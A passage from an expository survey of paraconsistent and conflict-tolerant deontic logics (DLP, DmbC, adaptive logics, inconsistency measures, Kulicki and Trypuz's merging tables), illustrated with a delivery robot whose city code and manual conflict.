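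Mishra and Sarma apply DLP to a scene from the *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna has a duty to fight for a kingdom that his enemies have taken unjustly. But his teachers, elders and relatives are in the army facing him, and he has a duty not to kill them. K stands for "Arjuna kills the enemy". Mishra and Sarma give K the value *both* in every ideal world, so OK and O¬K have that value too. Both obligations hold, and DLP does not derive arbitrary further duties from them.

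DLP represents Arjuna's conflict but does not resolve it. In the epic, Krishna resolves it by distinguishing duties for ordinary circumstances from duties for exceptional ones, and concludes that Arjuna must fight because he is at war. DLP cannot express this distinction. Mishra and Sarma suggest a version whose ideal worlds share the context of the actual world, but leave its development to future work.

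### Deontic logics of formal inconsistency

The consistency operator ∘ can also appear inside obligations. Coniglio defined a *logic of deontic inconsistency* as one in which Op and O¬p do not make everything obligatory unless a further formula, such as O∘p, marks p as deontically consistent. If the delivery robot's operator added O∘l, a later rule requiring an unlocked compartment would produce deontic explosion, while the conflict about the road would remain harmless.

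Vaz and Coniglio study a series of these logics, starting with a minimal one called DmbC. Their swap Kripke models give each statement A a pair of digits in each world. The first digit shows whether A is true, and the second shows whether ¬A is true. The pair can be (1,0), (1,1) or (0,1), but not (0,0), because these logics keep excluded middle.

The pairs resemble Belnap's marks, but the rules for calculating with them are looser. The model fixes only the first digit for a conjunction, a disjunction or an obligation. For example, the first digit of Op is 1 if the first digit of p is 1 in every ideal world, and the second digit of Op may then be 0 or 1.

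Because of this freedom, DmbC tolerates both kinds of conflict and distinguishes them. For R4 and R5, v can be plainly true in every ideal world while Ov has the pair (1,1), so the contradiction is confined to the statement about the duty and does not affect the robot's conduct. For R1 and R2, m must be (1,1) in every ideal world, but Om can be (1,0), and ¬Om does not follow.

The tradeoff is that in DmbC the falsity of a compound statement can no longer be calculated from its parts, as it can in FDE. One of De Morgan's laws therefore fails: ¬(A ∧ B) does not imply ¬A ∨ ¬B. The step from ¬¬A to A also fails, although Vaz and Coniglio restore it in a stronger system with an extra axiom. Both inferences hold in FDE.

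C₁ is the first in da Costa's infinite hierarchy of logics, and da Costa and Carnielli's method could in principle extend all of them. Vaz and Coniglio give the first explicit axioms and models for the whole deontic hierarchy. Higher members tolerate an obligation that conflicts with what C₁ᴰ treats as a strong prohibition, so they can represent Sophie's dilemma in that form. But each member has its own classical negation, and a conflict stated with that negation still explodes. Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the resulting grades of prohibition correspond to anything in real dilemmas.

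All of these logics keep excluded middle, so they cannot treat silence about the horn as a missing value. The logician Nicola Grana developed a logic called DA that is both paraconsistent, to accommodate ethical dilemmas and legal contradictions, and paracomplete, to accommodate gaps in ethical and legal systems. In a paracomplete logic, a statement and its negation can both fail.

### Robots that are on the road and off it

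The main objection to all these models for R1 and R2 is that the robot is both on the road and off it in every ideal world. Ideal worlds are supposed to guide action. Mishra and Sarma describe the ideal as something agents should strive for, and in SDL an agent learns what to do by examining it. But no robot can bring about such a world. The models also support O(m ∧ ¬m), a duty to do the impossible.

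In Middelburg's account of DLP, the same difficulty appears as a theorem, because Op and O¬p together imply that p ought to be inconsistent. The four-valued logic gives this result too once it has the consistency operator. Since m has the value *both* in every ideal world, ¬∘m is true in all of them. O¬∘m is therefore true and not false, unlike every other duty about the road, even though nobody wrote it as a rule.

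If Op means that p holds in every ideal world, and there is a single, non-empty set of ideal worlds, then Om and O¬m together imply that both m and ¬m hold in every ideal world, whatever the other details of the logic. Vaz and Coniglio also define *strict* models, in which p must be true and not false in every ideal world whenever Op holds. These models validate axiom D with the ordinary negation, but none of them contains an obligation conflict.

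*A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* accepts the contradiction instead. It argues that we can neither deny that moral dilemmas exist nor give up the deontic principles that turn them into contradictions, because both rest on intuitions at the foundation of morality. On this view, dilemmas are true contradictions in Priest's sense. This is a possible view of duties, since a legislature can perhaps create a duty and its denial by enacting both. It is much less convincing as a view of a robot's position, which is what the objection concerns.

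Belnap's informational reading handles the objection better. It treats an "ideal world" as a description of what the documents jointly demand rather than a way things could turn out, and such a description can be inconsistent, just as a store of reports can. This answers most of the metaphysical objection, but the objection still applies to guiding action, because a program cannot use an inconsistent description as a goal.

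### Treating obligations as reports about a code

One reply to the objection changes what O means. In 1969, Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine philosopher of law, distinguished norms from norm-propositions. A norm prescribes something ("Keep the compartment locked"), while a norm-proposition describes a body of norms ("The manual requires the robot to keep the compartment locked"). Under this reply, Op is a norm-proposition meaning that the code contains a norm requiring p.

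The distinction also answers an older puzzle, which is the starting point of *Uma semântica formal para lógicas de proposições normativas* (Jorge, 2020), a law thesis from the University of Brasília. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen observed that commands are neither true nor false, whereas logical inference concerns truth. Yet "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises" seem to imply "Keep this one". Jorge applies logic to norm-propositions, which are true or false, and only through them to the norms.

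Read in this way, Om and O¬m can both be true, because the city code contains one norm and the manual contains the other. This does not require the robot to be in two places at once.

A negated requirement such as "the code does not require the robot to record video" can mean two things. The code may contain no norm that requires recording, or it may contain a norm that denies the duty to record. Jorge finds an early form of this distinction in Alf Ross, who separated not accepting a norm from accepting its negation. With Belnap's marks, Ov lacks the told-true mark in the first case and has the told-false mark in the second.

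Jorge uses a deontic version of FDE because a description of a legal system must allow for both conflicts and gaps. He uses it to define rules that close gaps and to argue against Ronald Dworkin's thesis that every legal question has a single right answer. He also calls a legal system deontically decidable if it determines the deontic status of every state of affairs. The delivery robot's rules are not deontically decidable, because they leave the horn's status undetermined.

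*Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2013) likewise starts from a logic that allows conflicts and gaps. It then strengthens that base with adaptive logic, in which classical inferences hold except where the premises force a contradiction.

This reply is convincing for the rules as written but less so for what follows from them. No document contains a norm that requires m ∧ ¬m, yet the four-valued operator marks O(m ∧ ¬m) as told true. If "contains" is meant literally, the operator is wrong about this formula, and O should only look up norms in a list. A robot needs more than that, because it has to apply general rules to acts they do not name. If "contains" means "implies", somebody has to define what a conflicting code implies, and one candidate definition again uses the inconsistent ideal worlds.

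*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) allows norms to conflict but requires the obligations that people derive from them to be consistent. On that view, R1 and R2 can both be in the rule book, but a reasoner must resolve the conflict before deriving any obligation about the road.

### Keeping classical negation

The other reply keeps negation unchanged and weakens the principles that govern O. Suppose each normative source has its own set of consistent ideal worlds, and Op is true if p holds in every ideal world of at least one source. After the fire crew's order, the robot is on the road in all of the city code's ideal worlds and off it in all of the manual's. Om and O¬m are therefore both true, although no world contains a contradiction. O(m ∧ ¬m) is false because no source requires m ∧ ¬m, so the derivation of deontic explosion fails at its third line.

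Aggregation now combines only obligations that come from the same source. The manual requires a locked compartment and the city code requires video, so it doesn't follow that the robot ought to provide both, even though it easily could. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte) uses an adaptive logic to make the restriction depend on the context.

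The logic must also drop axiom D. Mishra and Sarma reconstruct an argument of Goble's that does not use aggregation, and it applies to Ada's duties to go to the circus and to attend the committee meeting. Going to the circus necessarily means missing the meeting, so by a version of inheritance she ought to miss the meeting. But she also ought to attend it, so by axiom D it is not the case that she ought to miss it, which is a contradiction. Axiom D fails in the model with separate sources, so the contradiction does not arise there.

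Logicians can instead restrict inheritance. Goble's DPM logics allow the step from Op to Oq only if p implies q and p is permitted, meaning that nothing forbids it. Since m ∧ ¬m is never permitted in these logics, nothing follows from a duty to bring it about. But ordinary inferences need extra premises. Strasser and colleagues note that the DPM logics come close to the strength of SDL only if the user adds certain statements.

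A weaker inheritance principle can also hide conflicts. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses inheritance to determine whether and where norms conflict. If the manual had required the robot to stay on the pavement without mentioning the road, a program would find the clash with R1 only by inferring that staying on the pavement implies keeping off the road.

Both restrictions avoid contradictory ideal worlds, which is an advantage for a rule set whose only defects are obligation conflicts. However, R4 and R5 still imply everything because negation remains classical. In the model with separate sources, ¬Ov means that no source requires recording, and R4 makes that false. An engineer could add a separate symbol for explicit denials of a duty, but would also have to supply its logic. *A paraconsistent multi-agent framework for dealing with normative conflicts*,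 by Beirlaen and Straßer, uses a paraconsistent logic to cover contradictory norms, clashes between obligations and permissions, and conflicts between agents.

The table assumes that prohibitions use the ordinary negation ¬. "Direct contradiction" includes the pair R6 and R7 if "permitted" means "not forbidden". The last column shows whether a logic can distinguish having no rule from explicitly denying a duty.

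| Logic | Obligation conflict (R1, R2) | Direct contradiction (R4, R5) | Does an obligation conflict imply a direct contradiction? | Gap distinct from denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDL | explodes | explodes | yes | no |
| Four-valued operator on FDE | tolerated | tolerated | yes | yes |
| DLP, based on LP | tolerated | tolerated | yes | no |
| C₁ᴰ, da Costa and Carnielli | tolerated | tolerated only if the act itself is contradictory | no | no |
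| DmbC, with swap Kripke models | tolerated | tolerated | no | no |
| Classical negation with weaker aggregation or inheritance | tolerated | explodes | no | no |

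## Which sound conclusions are lost, and how can they be recovered?

A logic that tolerates contradictions must also invalidate some everyday inferences. In the usual example from deontic logic, the laws of Smith's country require him to fight in the army or do alternative national service, and his religion forbids him to fight, so he ought to do national service. In symbols, O(f ∨ n) and O¬f give On. Lou Goble, in his chapter for Gabbay and colleagues, takes the case from John Horty and names it the Smith Argument.

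The delivery robot can face the same problem wherever a garage exit crosses the pavement. Suppose the city code requires it to stop or give way there, O(s ∨ g), while the manual forbids it to stop, O¬s, because stopping would block the exit. The robot ought to slow down and give way, Og.

Goble points out that neither the law nor Smith's religion requires national service on its own. That conclusion follows only from the two together, so if each duty is tagged with its source, no tag fits the conclusion. Smith, like the robot, needs a single "ought" that draws on both sources.

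### A counterexample without conflicting premises

In the four-valued obligation logic, the Smith argument is invalid. One ideal world is enough to refute it:

| Smith | Robot | Value in the ideal world | Value of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f, "fights" | s, "stops" | both | both |
| ¬f | ¬s | both | both |
| f ∨ n | s ∨ g | both | both |
| n, "does national service" | g, "gives way" | false | false |

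The premises O(f ∨ n) and O¬f are both marked told-true, but the conclusion On is not. The argument is disjunctive syllogism inside O, and it fails for the same reason it fails outside O.

Smith's two duties do not conflict. He can fulfil both by doing national service, and standard deontic logic (SDL) has a model in which he does. The counterexample adds a conflict by marking Of as told true in the table, although nobody has told Smith that he must fight. A valid argument has to hold in every model, and the four-valued logic allows models with conflicts that no rule created. The robot therefore can't conclude that it must give way, even if these are its only two rules.

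Logics that keep classical negation also have trouble deriving On, Smith's duty to serve. If each normative source has its own ideal worlds, On is false, because Smith fights in some of the law's ideal worlds and neither fights nor serves in some of his religion's. Goble's DPM logics, which restrict inheritance, come closer. In the version that keeps full aggregation, the premises combine into O(n ∧ ¬f), a duty to serve and not fight, but deriving On from this requires the further premise that nothing forbids serving without fighting.

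### What a conflict-tolerant logic should deliver

Goble wants a logic that tolerates conflicts without deontic explosion and still accounts for arguments like Smith's. In *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (2009), he tests several proposals against three criteria of adequacy, finds them all unsatisfactory and introduces his own logic.

He has also suggested a more technical test, which Strasser and colleagues adopt in a slightly adjusted form. Adding axiom D, which rules out conflicts, to a conflict-tolerant logic should restore SDL, because such a logic should differ from SDL only where tolerating conflicts requires it. The four-valued logic fails this test because the counterexample in the table is compatible with axiom D. Strasser and colleagues think the test is too lenient. They want a logic to yield every SDL conclusion whenever the premises are consistent in SDL, without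 an added axiom or premise.

There is a limit to how far an ordinary logic can go. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, considers Smith's argument alongside an even simpler one: if drivers ought to stay below fifty miles per hour, they ought to stay below a hundred. This is inheritance, and one instance of it leads from Op to O(p ∨ q). Together the two patterns bring back deontic explosion. After the fire crew's order, the robot could reason as follows:

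1. Om. (R1 and the crew's order)
2. O(m ∨ ¬l). (From 1, by inheritance)
3. O¬m. (R2)
4. O¬l. (From 2 and 3, by the Smith pattern)

This is the argument about the flooded robot again, moved inside O, and it would again order the robot to unlock its parcel compartment.

The derivation relies on two properties that logicians normally take for granted. Monotonicity means a conclusion still follows when someone adds premises. Cut means a conclusion already drawn can serve as a premise for the next one. Nair proves that no logic with both properties can accept the two patterns and avoid explosion. He thinks logical consequence must have both, since true premises would otherwise not guarantee a true conclusion. Good reasoning need not have both, because it's at least sensible to ask whether new information can make someone retract a conclusion.

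Rejecting line 2 alone does not avoid the problem in SDL, because Nair notes that the step follows from the Smith pattern itself if every logical truth is obligatory, as it is in SDL. Alf Ross raised a well-known doubt about this step in 1941: if you ought to post a letter, it sounds odd to conclude that you ought to post it or burn it. Denying that obligations ever conflict does not avoid the problem either, because reasons for action plainly do conflict, and both patterns look equally good for them.

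### Adding consistency as a premise

The consistency operator ∘, which marks a statement as behaving classically, offers a way to recover the robot's conclusion without giving up monotonicity or cut. The extra premise is O∘s, meaning that "the robot stops" behaves classically in every ideal world. The conclusion then follows in four steps:

1. By O¬s, s has the told-false mark in every ideal world.
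2. By O∘s, s has exactly one mark in every ideal world, so it lacks the told-true mark.
3. By O(s ∨ g), s ∨ g has the told-true mark in every ideal world. Since s lacks this mark, g must have it.
4. Og therefore has the told-true mark.

The operator ∘ has to appear inside O because the counterexample is about ideal worlds. Outside O, ∘s would only concern whether the robot actually stops.

But neither document contains O∘s, so somebody has to supply it. The city can vouch for its code and the manufacturer for its manual, but O∘s is a claim about all the documents taken together. The robot's operator would have to supply it, and would need to know that no combination of rules both requires and forbids stopping.

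Strasser and colleagues object that the DPM logics make the user add permissions by hand, and the same objection applies to ∘. The user must work out which premises are safe to add without help from the logic, and it is easy to make mistakes when the rules are complicated. In the workshop, before any fire crew has appeared, the robot's rules contain a ban on moving onto the road and no active duty to do so. An operator could reasonably add O∘m then. The first order from a fire crew would leave the rules without a model, and every statement would follow from them, as in SDL. Adding a consistency premise for every simple statement would turn the logic back into SDL.

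The premise is more useful when someone has the authority to guarantee it, such as an operator who rejects any document that disputes the locked compartment. For the other rules, it would be better for software to assume consistency by default and drop the assumption when a conflict appears.

### Assuming consistency until a conflict appears

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed, recover lost conclusions. Each has three components. The *lower limit logic* is a weak logic whose inferences always hold. The *abnormalities* are formulas that the adaptive logic assumes to be false unless the premises force them to be true. The *strategy* determines what to do when the premises imply that at least one of several abnormalities is true but not which one.

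Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, build such a logic for the duties of particular agents. They write □A, with a subscript for the agent, for "the agent brings it about that A", and ◇A for "A is consistent with what the agent does". This lets them express conflicts within one agent's duties and also between agents, as in Sophocles' play, where Antigone has a duty to bury her brother and Creon has a duty to keep him unburied.

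Their lower limit logic is PMDL, a deontic logic based on the Logic of Paradox. It tolerates all these conflicts, but the Smith argument fails in it. Beirlaen and Straßer call this a very high price and consider PMDL much too weak for everyday reasoning. It does, however, allow a weaker version of the argument. From O¬A and O(A ∨ B), PMDL derives

OB ∨ P(A ∧ ¬A),

which means that either B is obligatory or a contradiction is permitted. The second alternative describes exactly the kind of model that refuted Smith, with a world in which A is both true and false.

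The adaptive logic treats such permitted contradictions as abnormalities. When PMDL proves that either a conclusion or an abnormality holds, the adaptive logic allows the conclusion on the condition that the abnormality is false. Each line of a proof records its condition. If a later line establishes the abnormality, the earlier line is marked and no longer counts as derived.

Beirlaen and Straßer illustrate this with a five-line proof that fits the garage exit case exactly. Here □ and ◇ refer to the robot. After line 3, the city amends its code to permit robots to stop at garage exits.

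| Line | Formula | Basis | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O□¬s | manual | none |
| 2 | O□(s ∨ g) | city code | none |
| 3 | O□g | lines 1 and 2 | P◇(s ∧ ¬s) is false |
| 4 | P□s | amended city code | none |
| 5 | P◇(s ∧ ¬s) | lines 1 and 4 | none |

At line 3, the robot has a duty to give way, provided that "stops" behaves consistently. Line 1 means that in every ideal world the robot does not stop, and line 4 means that in at least one it does. In that world it both stops and does not stop, which gives line 5. The condition on line 3 then fails, so line 3 is marked and the duty to give way no longer counts as derived.

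Conflicts about other matters do not have this effect. The fire crew's order creates an abnormality about m, but the condition of line 3 only mentions s, so the robot still has to give way at garage exits while its rules about the road conflict. SDL would derive everything from these conflicting rules, and PMDL would not derive the duty even without the conflict. Beirlaen and Straßer prove that when there are no conflicts, their logic yields exactly the same conclusions as its classical counterpart, which contains SDL. It therefore meets the stricter test that Strasser and colleagues proposed.

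Withdrawing the duty to give way at line 5 seems excessive, though. The amended code permits stopping but does not require it, so the robot can still obey every rule by giving way without stopping, and a sensible driver would give way. The logic withdraws the duty because it treats the clash between a permission and a prohibition as a contradiction about the act.

### Two strategies for an unidentified conflict

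Beirlaen and Straßer's second example shows why an adaptive logic needs a strategy. Suppose the robot must stop or give way, must reverse or give way, and must neither stop nor reverse. Another rule permits it to stop or reverse. This clashes with the ban, but PMDL can derive only that there is an abnormality about stopping or one about reversing.

The *reliability* strategy treats both statements as unreliable. It marks every line that assumes either one is consistent, so the conclusion that the robot must give way is lost. The *minimal abnormality* strategy assumes that there are no more contradictions than necessary, and therefore that only one of the two statements is contradictory. If that statement is "stops", the duty to give way follows from the rule about reversing, and if it is "reverses", the duty follows from the rule about stopping. The strategy keeps the conclusion because it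 follows in either case.

Minimal abnormality gives the better answer here, since the robot can comply with everything by giving way and doing neither of the other things. Strasser and colleagues say it is harder to compute. It also can't recover the duty in the five-line proof, where line 5 identifies the contradictory statement outright.

Under reliability, a proof from all four premises can derive the duty to give way before it derives the disjunction of abnormalities. The duty is then withdrawn, although nobody has added a rule. Marks can also come off later in the proof. Beirlaen and Straßer therefore count a conclusion as *finally derived* only if its line is unmarked and any continuation that marks it can be extended so that the mark comes off. A robot with half a second to decide may have to act on a conclusion that a longer proof would have withdrawn.

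Like DLP, PMDL has no value for a normative gap and turns every obligation conflict into a direct contradiction. Beirlaen and Straßer acknowledge that Priest does not think conflicting obligations imply a direct contradiction. For readers who agree with him, they describe a variant that omits the two rules that produce it. The adaptive layer then applies those rules only where no conflict prevents it.

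### Measuring the conflict that a denial would add

Proof by refutation accepts every statement once the rules contradict each other. But we can still test whether adding a statement's negation makes the conflict worse. In *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures*, Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues use this test to define what follows from a set of norms.

Input/output logic, a framework by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, has no obligation operator O. Each norm pairs a condition with what ought to be the case when that condition holds. The facts trigger some of the norms, and the output is everything that follows classically from what those norms require. A user can also impose constraints, statements that the output must be consistent with.

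Arieli and colleagues compare six measures of conflict in such a system. The best is the smallest number of norms one must delete to restore consistency. Under this measure, a statement A follows if adding ¬A as a constraint increases that number.

For the garage exit, the calculation goes like this:

1. The two norms, "stop or give way" and "do not stop", are consistent. The measure is 0.
2. Add the constraint that the robot does not give way. The two norms together imply that it does, so one of them has to go. The measure is 1.
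3. Since 1 is greater than 0, the robot ought to give way.

Suppose the city adds a norm that the robot must stop. This contradicts the manual, so the measure is 1 even before we add the constraint that the robot does not give way. After we add it, deleting the manual's norm is still enough, because a robot that stops satisfies both of the city's norms. The measure stays at 1, and the duty to give way no longer follows.

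¬A has to enter as a constraint, because Arieli and colleagues also tried adding it as a fact, with poor results. If the only norm is that the compartment must be locked, the fact that it is unlocked means that the robot has violated the norm, not that the norm is inconsistent. The measure therefore remains 0, and even the duty to lock does not follow.

Many combinations of measure and definition fail in other ways. For example, one measure counts the norms involved in some minimal conflict, and one definition accepts A if adding A lowers the measure. Together, they can recommend both an act and its opposite. But Arieli and colleagues prove that combining the deletion measure with constraints always gives jointly consistent recommendations. These recommendations also include everything that follows from the standard cautious method in input/output logic, which accepts only what follows from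 every maximal consistent set of norms.

The deletion measure sometimes goes further than that, because it counts how many norms each option violates. In an example by Arieli and colleagues, one norm requires ¬p, a second requires p ∧ u and a third requires p ∧ v. The cautious method supports neither p nor ¬p, but the deletion measure supports p, since acting on p violates one norm and acting on ¬p violates two.

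Arieli and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it would be risky for the robot. Suppose the manual has one rule to stay off the road and keep the lights on, and another to stay off the road and keep below walking pace. When a fire crew orders the robot onto the road, these two norms outnumber the city's one, and the recommendation is to stay off the road. If the manufacturer had put the same content into a single rule, there would have been a tie and no recommendation about the road. Whether a fire engine gets through should not depend on how a technical writer divides up sentences. Weights or priorities for the norms could correct this, but somebody would have to assign them.

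This version of input/output logic cannot express some of the robot's rules. Its norms state only what ought to be the case, so they can express R4, the duty to record video, but not R5, which denies that duty. It also has no norms that grant permissions, such as R6 for the cycle path, although other versions do.

### What a new rule changes

The table compares the methods on the same case. The robot starts with R3, the duty to keep its compartment locked, and the two rules about garage exits. The city then adds a rule that the robot must stop at garage exits.

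| Method | Give way, before the new rule | Give way, after it | Stop, after it | Lock, after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-valued logic alone | does not follow | does not follow | required and forbidden | required |
| Four-valued logic with the premise O∘s | required | required and forbidden | required and forbidden | required and forbidden |
| Adaptive logic | required | withdrawn | required and forbidden | required |
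| Deletion measure with constraints | required | withdrawn | no recommendation | required |

With the premise O∘s, the new rule cancels no earlier conclusions, because the logic is monotonic. Instead, it makes every statement follow, including a duty to unlock the compartment. The operator can prevent this by manually removing O∘s in time, but that withdraws the duty to give way, just as the other two methods do.

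Withdrawing the conclusion that the robot must give way is reasonable in this case, because it depended on the ban on stopping, which the city has now contradicted. The difficulty is that earlier checks may not hold once a document is added. If an engineer has proved in a monotonic logic that the robot must give way, the proof stays valid when a fourth document is added. With an adaptive logic or an inconsistency measure, the engineer has to check again, even if the new document never mentions giving way.

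Adaptive proofs make conclusions easier to recheck when rules change, because every line includes its condition. When the city adds its rule about stopping, software can find the conclusions that assume "stops" is consistent and re-examine those. The deletion measure doesn't record what each recommendation depends on, so the program has to repeat the calculation for each one before keeping it. The measure also gives no recommendation about whether the robot should stop, and someone who reads only the recommendations couldn't distinguish this from the absence of a recommendation about the horn.

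## What status should an action have when one rule requires it and another forbids it?

In both the four-valued obligation logic and the adaptive logics, moving onto the road is required and forbidden after the fire crew's order. This accurately describes the delivery robot's rules, but the robot's controller needs a single answer to act on, and an investigator needs one to judge afterwards whether the robot behaved properly. In *Multivalued Logics for Conflicting Norms*, Kulicki and Trypuz (2016) look for that answer by merging, which means computing one status for an action from the statuses that several sources give it.

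### Statuses for actions, truth values for statements

Deontic action logic applies O to the name of an action, such as "moving onto the road", rather than to a statement, such as "the robot moves onto the road", as the earlier logics did. Kulicki and Trypuz, in *How to build a deontic action logic*, trace this approach to von Wright's 1951 paper and to one that the philosopher Jerzy Kalinowski published in 1953. Kalinowski thought that some kinds of action are always good, some are always bad, and the rest are neutral because they are good on some occasions and bad on others. He counted good actions as obligatory and bad ones as forbidden.

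An action's status is its deontic value, which is separate from the truth value of a statement about the action. "The robot is obliged to move onto the road" is true if moving onto the road has the deontic value obligatory, and false if it has any other value. Since no statement is both true and false, all classical inferences between statements remain valid, including disjunctive syllogism. The approach also does not use ideal worlds, so it does not need a world in which the robot is both on the road and off it.

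The formal language contains only statements about duties and compounds of these, so it cannot express a plain fact such as e, "an emergency crew orders the robot onto the road". The software must therefore decide whether R1 applies before it looks up any status. If the microphone picks up an order but the camera shows no crew, the tables cannot record that disagreement. They record only whether the city code requires the robot to move or does not address it.

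### Three ways to merge

A normative source is a body of rules with one author. Kulicki and Trypuz assume that each source makes every action obligatory, forbidden or neutral, and that there is no doubt about which. In their example, a person's religion requires attendance at a Sunday service, and the person's employer does not regulate free time. Merging obligatory with neutral gives obligatory, so the person goes to the service. A conflict arises when the person's partner wants to go hiking for the whole of Sunday, which would mean missing the service.

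The three merging tables differ only when one source requires the action and another forbids it. The third table's name means roughly "in doubt, whatever you like".

| One source | Another source | Pessimistic | Optimistic | In dubio quodlibet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| obligatory | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
| obligatory | neutral | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
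| neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| forbidden | neutral | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| obligatory | forbidden | forbidden | obligatory | neutral |

The pessimistic table comes from the logician M. Fisher, who extended Kalinowski's system in 1961. In it, forbidden overrides obligatory, and obligatory overrides neutral. The optimistic table puts obligatory first. Neither table gives rules weights, so under the pessimistic one a single prohibition from a minor document overrides any number of duties.

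In the last column, the two norms cancel each other out. With only three values this leads to a problem. Suppose that the fire service has its own regulations, which also require the robot to move onto the road:

1. Merge the city code with the fire regulations. Both require moving, so the result is obligatory. Then merge this with the manual, which forbids moving. The result is neutral.
2. Merge the city code with the manual first. The result is neutral. Then merge this with the fire regulations, which require moving. The result is obligatory.

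The same three documents produce two different statuses depending on how they are grouped, so the operation is not associative. In a robot, the status of moving onto the road could then depend on the order in which a technician loaded the files.

It happens because "neutral" covers both an action that no source regulates and an action whose norms have cancelled out. Kulicki and Trypuz therefore split it into two values, *neither* and *both*, and adapt Belnap's structure to actions. Merging pools the marks from the two sources, as the operation ⊕ does in Belnap's information order:

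| Merged with | forbidden | neither | both | obligatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **forbidden** | forbidden | forbidden | both | both |
| **neither** | forbidden | neither | both | obligatory |
| **both** | both | both | both | both |
| **obligatory** | both | obligatory | both | obligatory |

Both groupings of the three documents now give the value *both*. Further documents cannot change it, because *both* merged with anything is still *both*.

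In statements about duties, though, Kulicki and Trypuz still treat *both* as a kind of neutrality. An action with this value counts as neither obligatory nor forbidden, and therefore as permitted, since "permitted" in their system only means "not forbidden".

Kulicki and Trypuz, in *Doing the right things*, also try a table that leaves open the result of combining a good action with a bad one. The result may be good, bad or neutral, depending on how good the one action is and how bad the other is. This seems closer to how people judge such cases, but someone has to decide the result each time.

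### Antigone's two options

Kulicki and Trypuz test their tables on Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon, the new ruler of Thebes, has ordered that the body of Polyneices must lie unburied on the battlefield. His sister Antigone believes that divine law requires her to bury him. Complying with the edict and complying with divine law are each obligatory, and the opposite of an obligatory action is forbidden. Each of her options therefore combines something obligatory with something forbidden:

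| Option | Under Creon's edict | Under divine law | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Four-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bury him | forbidden | obligatory | forbidden | obligatory | both |
| Leave him unburied | obligatory | forbidden | forbidden | obligatory | both |

On the pessimistic view, Antigone does wrong whatever she chooses, as tragedies usually present such a choice. The optimistic view is that she does her duty either way, because the norm that counts is always the one she followed. The four-valued system makes both options neutral. Kulicki and Trypuz add that if anyone is responsible for the situation, it is whoever issued the norms.

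Kulicki and Trypuz accept that no logic can choose for an agent in a genuine dilemma. They want instead a consistent verdict on what the agent does. Their tables are therefore better suited to an investigator evaluating an action than to a controller choosing one.

The pessimistic verdict, which forbids both burying Polyneices and leaving him unburied, has a technical flaw that would matter in software. The system defines an action as forbidden when its opposite is obligatory, so the opposite of burying him is obligatory. It avoids a contradiction only because it does not treat leaving him unburied as the opposite of burying him, as Kulicki and Trypuz acknowledge in a footnote.

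A programmer might well store a status for moving onto the road and compute the status of staying off it as the opposite. Under the pessimistic table, moving would then be forbidden and staying off obligatory. If the programmer had stored a status for staying off instead, staying off would be forbidden and moving obligatory. The optimistic table's result also depends on which status is stored. The four-valued table's result does not, because swapping "obligatory" and "forbidden" before merging gives the same result as swapping them afterward.

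### Duties that do not conflict

The tables also apply when one action fits two descriptions and the agent could easily have avoided the bad one. Leave R2 aside for a moment and suppose that the robot only has to obey the fire crew (R1) and keep its compartment locked (R3). It can do both. Merging the statuses for each complete course of action gives this:

| Course of action | Under R1 | Under R3 | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Four-valued |
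| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves, locked | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
| Moves, unlocked | obligatory | forbidden | forbidden | obligatory | both |
| Stays, locked | forbidden | obligatory | forbidden | obligatory | both |
| Stays, unlocked | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the pessimistic table gives sensible verdicts throughout. Under the optimistic table, driving onto the road with the compartment open counts as obligatory. In the four-valued system it counts as permitted, because that system treats *both* as neutral. In each case, obeying the fire crew excuses a breach that the robot had no need to commit.

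When R2 is restored, every row includes one required and one forbidden element concerning the road. The pessimistic table then forbids all four courses of action, the optimistic table makes all four obligatory, and the four-valued table gives all four the value *both*. As with deontic explosion, a conflict about the road has removed the distinction between a locked compartment and an open one. A program can prevent this by keeping separate statuses for moving and locking. Locking then stays obligatory in all three systems.

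Another drawback of computing a combined action's status from its parts is that, in all three systems, if two actions are each permitted, then so is doing both. A city that permits robots to use the cycle path and permits them to tow trailers therefore could not forbid them to tow trailers on the cycle path.

The rule about garage exits fails for the same reason. "Stop or give way" forbids the robot from neither stopping nor giving way. In these systems, a combination is forbidden only if at least one of its parts is forbidden, so the rule implies that the robot either has a duty to stop or has a duty to give way, though it was meant to leave the choice open. Kulicki and Trypuz say they are exploring the consequences of calculating a combination's status from its parts and do not claim that this matches every intuition about duties.

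The robot's other two disagreements barely show up in this method. R5 denies a duty to record video but makes recording neither obligatory nor forbidden, so the privacy annex can only give it the value *neither*, as if the annex had never mentioned video. Merging this with R4 makes recording obligatory in every system, and the denial is lost. Similarly, R6 leaves the cycle path at *neither* and R7 makes it forbidden. Kulicki and Trypuz list this second case, an action that one system explicitly permits and another forbids, among their open questions. Their method handles obligation conflicts, but a designer who needs to know about direct contradictions must also keep Belnap's marks on statements.

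### Keeping the conflict visible

In *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020) object to treating an action that is both obligatory and forbidden as neutral. They imagine Richard, who is deciding whether to walk through the centre of Bayreuth. If nothing depends on it, his choice is neutral. But suppose he has told his friends he will meet them in the centre at three o'clock, and has also agreed to see his supervisor at the university at the same time. Going to the centre is then both obligatory and forbidden, and he has a reason to arrange things better in future, which is hidden if both situations count as neutral.

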